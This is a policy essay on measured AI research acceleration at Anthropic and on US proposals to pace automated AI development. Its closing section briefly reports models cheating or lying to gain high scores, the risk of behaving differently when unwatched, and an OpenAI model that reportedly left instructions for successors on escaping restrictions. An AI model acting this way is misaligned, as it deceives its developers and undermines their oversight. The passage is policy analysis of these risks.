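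Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly by saying that the details could show others how to go faster.

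Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have at the earlier pace. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Three assessments within four months show how uncertain the measurement is. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic publicly put the acceleration below a factor of 2, but called a higher factor plausible in the private version of its report. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by mid-July, although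 most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, it told US financial regulators that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

Anthropic's two statements are compatible, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall direction. But they suggest that a legal threshold based on the speed of AI progress would be hard to apply. Benchmark scores rise only after the research behind them is finished, and Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had in the past noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. A law would have to use earlier signs, such as how much compute agents use to run experiments, or accept forecasts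 that a court would find hard to review.

There is also evidence against a lasting acceleration. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speedup as of August, according to Fist and colleagues. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the scores of public models alone fit a single jump with the release of Mythos and growth at the old rate otherwise. The faster trend becomes clear only when METR adds Anthropic's unreleased models. Those models are evidence of acceleration, but they come from one company over one year, and a few unusually good models can look like a new trend in so short a period.

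Fist and colleagues list reasons a speedup might fade. Experiments may run short of compute, each further gain may take more research, and progress on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, may not carry over to messier work. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted that part of the analysis. The measured acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, but at the end of 2026 it was still unknown whether it would continue or whether other developers had seen the same.

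### What the proposals would require

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories included chief executives, co-founders and chief scientists, according to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, from the Office of Rep. George Whitesides. Three other proposals followed in the next few months: IFP's 23 recommendations, a bill in Congress and a statement from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns against AI risks.

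| Proposal | What it would require | What it would measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | Government support for developing technical and governance tools | Not specified | Open letter without legal force |
| IFP recommendations, August | Risk guidelines, money for verification, some new disclosure laws | Automation of tasks, human review, use of compute, pace of progress | Recommendations without legal force |
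| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, August | Disclosure on request by developers that agree to federal testing | Use of AI in development, especially without human review | Introduced in the House, with no later action found |
| FLI statement, September | Immediate limits on recursive self-improvement until research makes it safe | Not specified | Public statement without legal force |

None of these would itself forbid a particular experiment, unlike the superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar proposed. Fist and colleagues call the word "pacing" vague and try to make it precise with an if-then rule. Officials would decide in advance which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for it. If a developer passed one, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to safety research or to running and applying existing models. Fist and colleagues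 give illustrative thresholds, including a certain rate of improvement between model versions and an AI system finding a practical way to break widely used encryption.

The list of measurements is more useful than the example thresholds. It includes how often people review each type of task, how much compute goes to experiments designed by AI and to those designed by people, and how far a company's internal models are ahead of its public ones. But the IFP report would leave disclosure of most of these figures voluntary, so a developer could stop publishing any that looked alarming. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how models should behave.

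The IFP paper also recommends giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests frontier models, at least $84 million a year. It proposes that government and industry form a joint body to develop verification technology. By some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work in that field. This spending would be worthwhile even if AI research stopped accelerating, because the same technology could verify other rules on compute.

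George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, sponsored the *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, to assess trends in AI systems' ability to do AI research. The agency could sign a pre-release testing agreement only if the developer promised to disclose, on request, how much AI had helped to develop the model. Officials could ask for figures the company already keeps, an estimate of the work AI did without human review, and the method behind the estimate. They would also have to test whether the model could do AI research autonomously.

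Harrigan's office told the press that testing would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*. A developer that objected to the new questions could refuse an agreement, and the agency would then lose the chance to test its models before release. The bill is also weak on internal use. Its disclosure duty applies to models submitted for testing before release, but the systems behind the acceleration at Anthropic were unreleased. PolicyRisk's *Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act* lists the bill, H.R. 10180, as introduced. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

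Fist and colleagues describe two other bills that would cover internal models. The FRONTIER Act would require confidential reports on catastrophic risks from using these models. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report on an internal model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. Taken literally, the word "unprompted" could exempt most of the work that Claude "leads", since a person starts it with a prompt.

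FLI's proposal is the only one of the four that asks for immediate limits. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) wants countries to pressure companies to limit recursive self-improvement "until the research to make it safe has been done", and to invest in hardware verification for a future agreement between the United States and China. He doesn't define the term or name an official who would decide when the research was sufficient. Depending on the definition, his limit could cover every programmer with a coding assistant or only a system that no laboratory has disclosed.

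Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, also thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop when it matters more. Dean Ball opposed binding standards in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), mainly because he doubted policymakers could design good ones. METR's findings make waiting look riskier than it did then, but the vague definitions in several of these proposals support his doubt.

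### Three cases of automated research

Restrictions on algorithmic research often fail because nobody can predict what a method will lead to. A rule on automated research could avoid that problem because it would be based on how the work is done. Whether this category is clearer depends on where the rule draws the line between AI systems that assist researchers and those that work autonomously.

In the first case, an engineer at a frontier developer uses a coding assistant and reads every change before accepting it. In the second, a researcher chooses 100 experiments, and agents write the code, run the tests and report the results. In the third, agents choose the experiments themselves and use each result to plan the next experiment, while a person reads a weekly summary.

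| Definition | Coding assistant | Agents run chosen experiments | Agents choose experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use of AI that speeds up AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Work without human review | Not covered | Depends on whether anyone checks the code and results | Mostly covered |
| AI "leads" the task, in Anthropic's sense | Probably not covered | Probably covered | Covered |
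| AI runs the entire process | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered if people still set the goal |

Restricting AI coding assistants would be far too broad. Several laboratories report that AI writes a majority of their new code, so a restriction would apply to nearly everyone who works there. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told CityNews that researchers had been using one generation of models to write code for the next for years. Requiring laboratories to report such use might be reasonable, but the reports would provide little information about danger.

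The best place for a stricter rule is between the other two cases. The rule would apply if an agent, rather than a person, chose the experiment. Officials could usually check this in a company's logs, and they would not need to predict whether a faster attention method will matter in five years.

But companies could easily turn human choice into a formality, for example by having an employee approve an agent's 1,000 daily proposals with one click. A rule could instead require a named person to read each proposal and record a reason before the experiment starts. If this took 15 minutes per proposal, one person could approve 32 experiments in an eight-hour day, and the company would need 32 people to approve 1,000. The requirement would therefore limit how quickly companies could start experiments, which is roughly what supporters of pacing want. It would also push companies towards fewer and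 larger experiments, so officials would have to monitor the compute used as well as the number of experiments.

The rule would still need a definition of AI research. Code that an agent writes to speed up model training may look similar to code that speeds up a customer database, which is ordinary software engineering. Limiting the rule to agents with access to a frontier developer's training systems would settle most cases. But it would leave out small companies and hidden groups, which the government would have to regulate through controls on chips and model weights.

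Automated research is therefore a clearer category than algorithmic research, but a rule based on it would restrict less. It would limit how quickly a company can search for better methods, while human researchers could still find the same ones. A government that wants a long halt would still need to restrict the methods themselves.

### The cost to safety research

Critics can object that limits on research agents would slow work on AI safety just when it is most urgent. Fist and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic's models and two human researchers each had five to seven days to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97% and the people by 23%. This was a single project, run by a company that sells the models. But if agents are that useful, banning them from choosing experiments could delay important safety results.

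Fist and colleagues reply that a limit should redirect resources rather than remove them. Developers could move compute from the riskiest automated research to agents working on safety. But officials would again have to separate safety research from capability research, and an agent's stated purpose is poor evidence of which kind it is doing.

Another possible reply draws on Christiano's argument that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat or lie to get them, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. If so, safety research by agents is valuable mainly when people can check the result. Anthropic's experiment had a measurable score, but many safety questions have none, such as whether a model would behave well when it believed nobody was watching. A flawed agent might also make its successor less safe without anyone noticing. Fist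 and colleagues cite an incident in which an OpenAI model reportedly left instructions for future models on how to escape the company's restrictions, though what the instructions said was still unclear.

The objection is therefore strong against a ban on research agents but much weaker against requiring people to review the agents' work, which they should do for safety research anyway. A regulator could let agents test and monitor existing models freely, but require human approval before a developer uses anything they discover to change how it trains the next frontier model. This requirement would slow some useful safety methods, including any successor to RLHF, but would have little effect on the search for flaws in models that people already use.
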